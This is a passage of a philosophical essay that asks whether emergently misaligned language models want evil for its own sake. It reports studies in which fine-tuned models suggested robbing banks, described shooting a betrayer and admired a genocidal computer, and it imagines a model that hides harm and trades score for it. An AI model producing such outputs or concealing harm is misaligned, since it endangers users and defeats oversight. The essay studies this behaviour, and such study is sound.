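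Other answers offer other goods, such as money or getting even. When asked for ways to get money quickly, a GPT-4o that Wang and colleagues had trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. These are terrible suggestions, but they answer the question. Schreiber and Goldstein asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete a sentence about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, it said it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it said it would find the person, make them beg for their life and shoot them.

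The answer closest to Velleman's Satan concerns Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream". Futurism reports that a GPT-4o trained on insecure code expressed admiration for the computer in the story, which wipes out most of humanity and keeps five people alive to torture "for eternity out of spite and hatred". The model gave no further purpose for the torture. But it also mentioned that the computer had become self-aware and won a war, so the model may have admired the computer's power. Finding out would have required asking it Anscombe's next question, what was so good about the spite.

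None of these models' answers included a claim to want something because it was bad. High scores for "evil" in the experiments don't show such a desire either. Li and colleagues, for example, had another language model rate how harmful, deceptive or evil each answer was, and an answer can score highly whatever reason it gives.

The answers may sound like Anscombe's Satan because the models learned from stories about villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activated the features behind misalignment in four open models, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Strengthening one such feature made a model output, "One world, one people, all worshipping me". Writers usually give villains a motive because readers would find a villain without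 one hard to understand. If the models learned villainy from such stories, their answers are good evidence of how people imagine evil but not of whether anything could want evil for its own sake.

The stories may not be enough to produce the behaviour, however. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on the documents themselves did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Either the conversational format matters, because it puts the model in the role of speaker, or text written by models has some special effect.

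### Is the model only playing a villain?

On the role-play view, a misaligned model plays an evil character without desiring evil, like an actor playing Satan on stage. Its training determines which character it plays. The persona features and the comic tone of many answers fit this view. But simple obedience does not explain the role, because a model trained to go along with harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment, and the model trained on insecure code gives malicious answers to people who have asked for nothing harmful.

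Li and colleagues argue that the model has not simply become an evil character, which would be harmful whatever the question. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how closely each test question resembled the harmful training data. The misaligned models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Ordinary models told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

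This is a problem for the idea that a single villain has taken over the model. It is at least as much of a problem for the idea that the model has acquired a settled desire for evil, which ought to show itself in many situations. In an extreme example, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip, and none to someone bored on a road trip. A desire to harm people would not normally depend on whether the conversation involved fishing, but a role might if the training had attached it to a certain kind of scene.

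Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that the training damages a model's ability to play characters at all. They gave models a questionnaire on moral values. Ordinary models playing toxic characters gave low ratings to care and fairness, while most of the models trained on insecure code, answering without a role, rated both highly. But these models tended to rate every kind of value highly, so they were hardly distinguishing between them, whereas Velleman's Satan knows what is good and wants the opposite. When playing assigned roles, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning and 73% after training on insecure code. Even training on secure code raised this to 48%, so some of the change is unrelated to malice. A confused model is a worse candidate for perverse desire than a model playing a villain, because desiring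 the bad as bad requires a fairly clear idea of what is bad.

Researchers can reverse the change quickly, but this is weak evidence that the model was playing a role. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost completely removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly rapid recovery in a model trained on risky financial advice, but the safe answers in the new data were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. A person can also quickly abandon a mistaken conviction after hearing the right argument, and we don't conclude from this that he was acting.

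Misaligned models also describe themselves as more harmful than they did before, and *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that these self-ratings change back when the models are realigned. The ratings don't show whether the models have bad desires, because we would expect the same ratings from an agent that knew it had such desires and from one that was playing a villain.

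It is also unclear what "only" playing a villain means if there is no actor behind the part. Qureshi summarises an interview in which Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, guesses that most of a model's sophisticated agency works through its personas rather than through a hidden alien agent. If he is right, the helpful assistant is a persona too. We could say that neither the assistant nor the villain wants anything, or that both do, but we could not dismiss the villain's desires as pretence while accepting the assistant's as real. By contrast, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a model can have a concept of goodness without being moved by it. The same should hold for a concept of evil, so a strong toxic persona feature would not show that the model wants evil.

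The role-play view would be hard to defend if a model's malice stopped depending on the scene. Suppose a model trained on insecure code kept harming people in long, dull tasks unlike its training data, whether it was playing a librarian or a travel agent. Suppose it also hid the harm and accepted a lower score to cause it. Hiding the harm would be evidence that the model was not playing a villain for an audience. It would then be reasonable to say that the model had an aim of its own.

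Even that model might be like Anscombe's Satan rather than Velleman's. To test this, we would have to offer it a choice between two equally bad harms, one that would bring it power and one that would bring it nothing. A model that saw good in ruling people should prefer the first. If it chose the pointless harm just as readily, stopped choosing an act once it was told the act was harmless, and never mentioned safety, freedom or amusement in its reasoning, it would be a much better candidate for an agent that wants the bad as bad than any model in these experiments.
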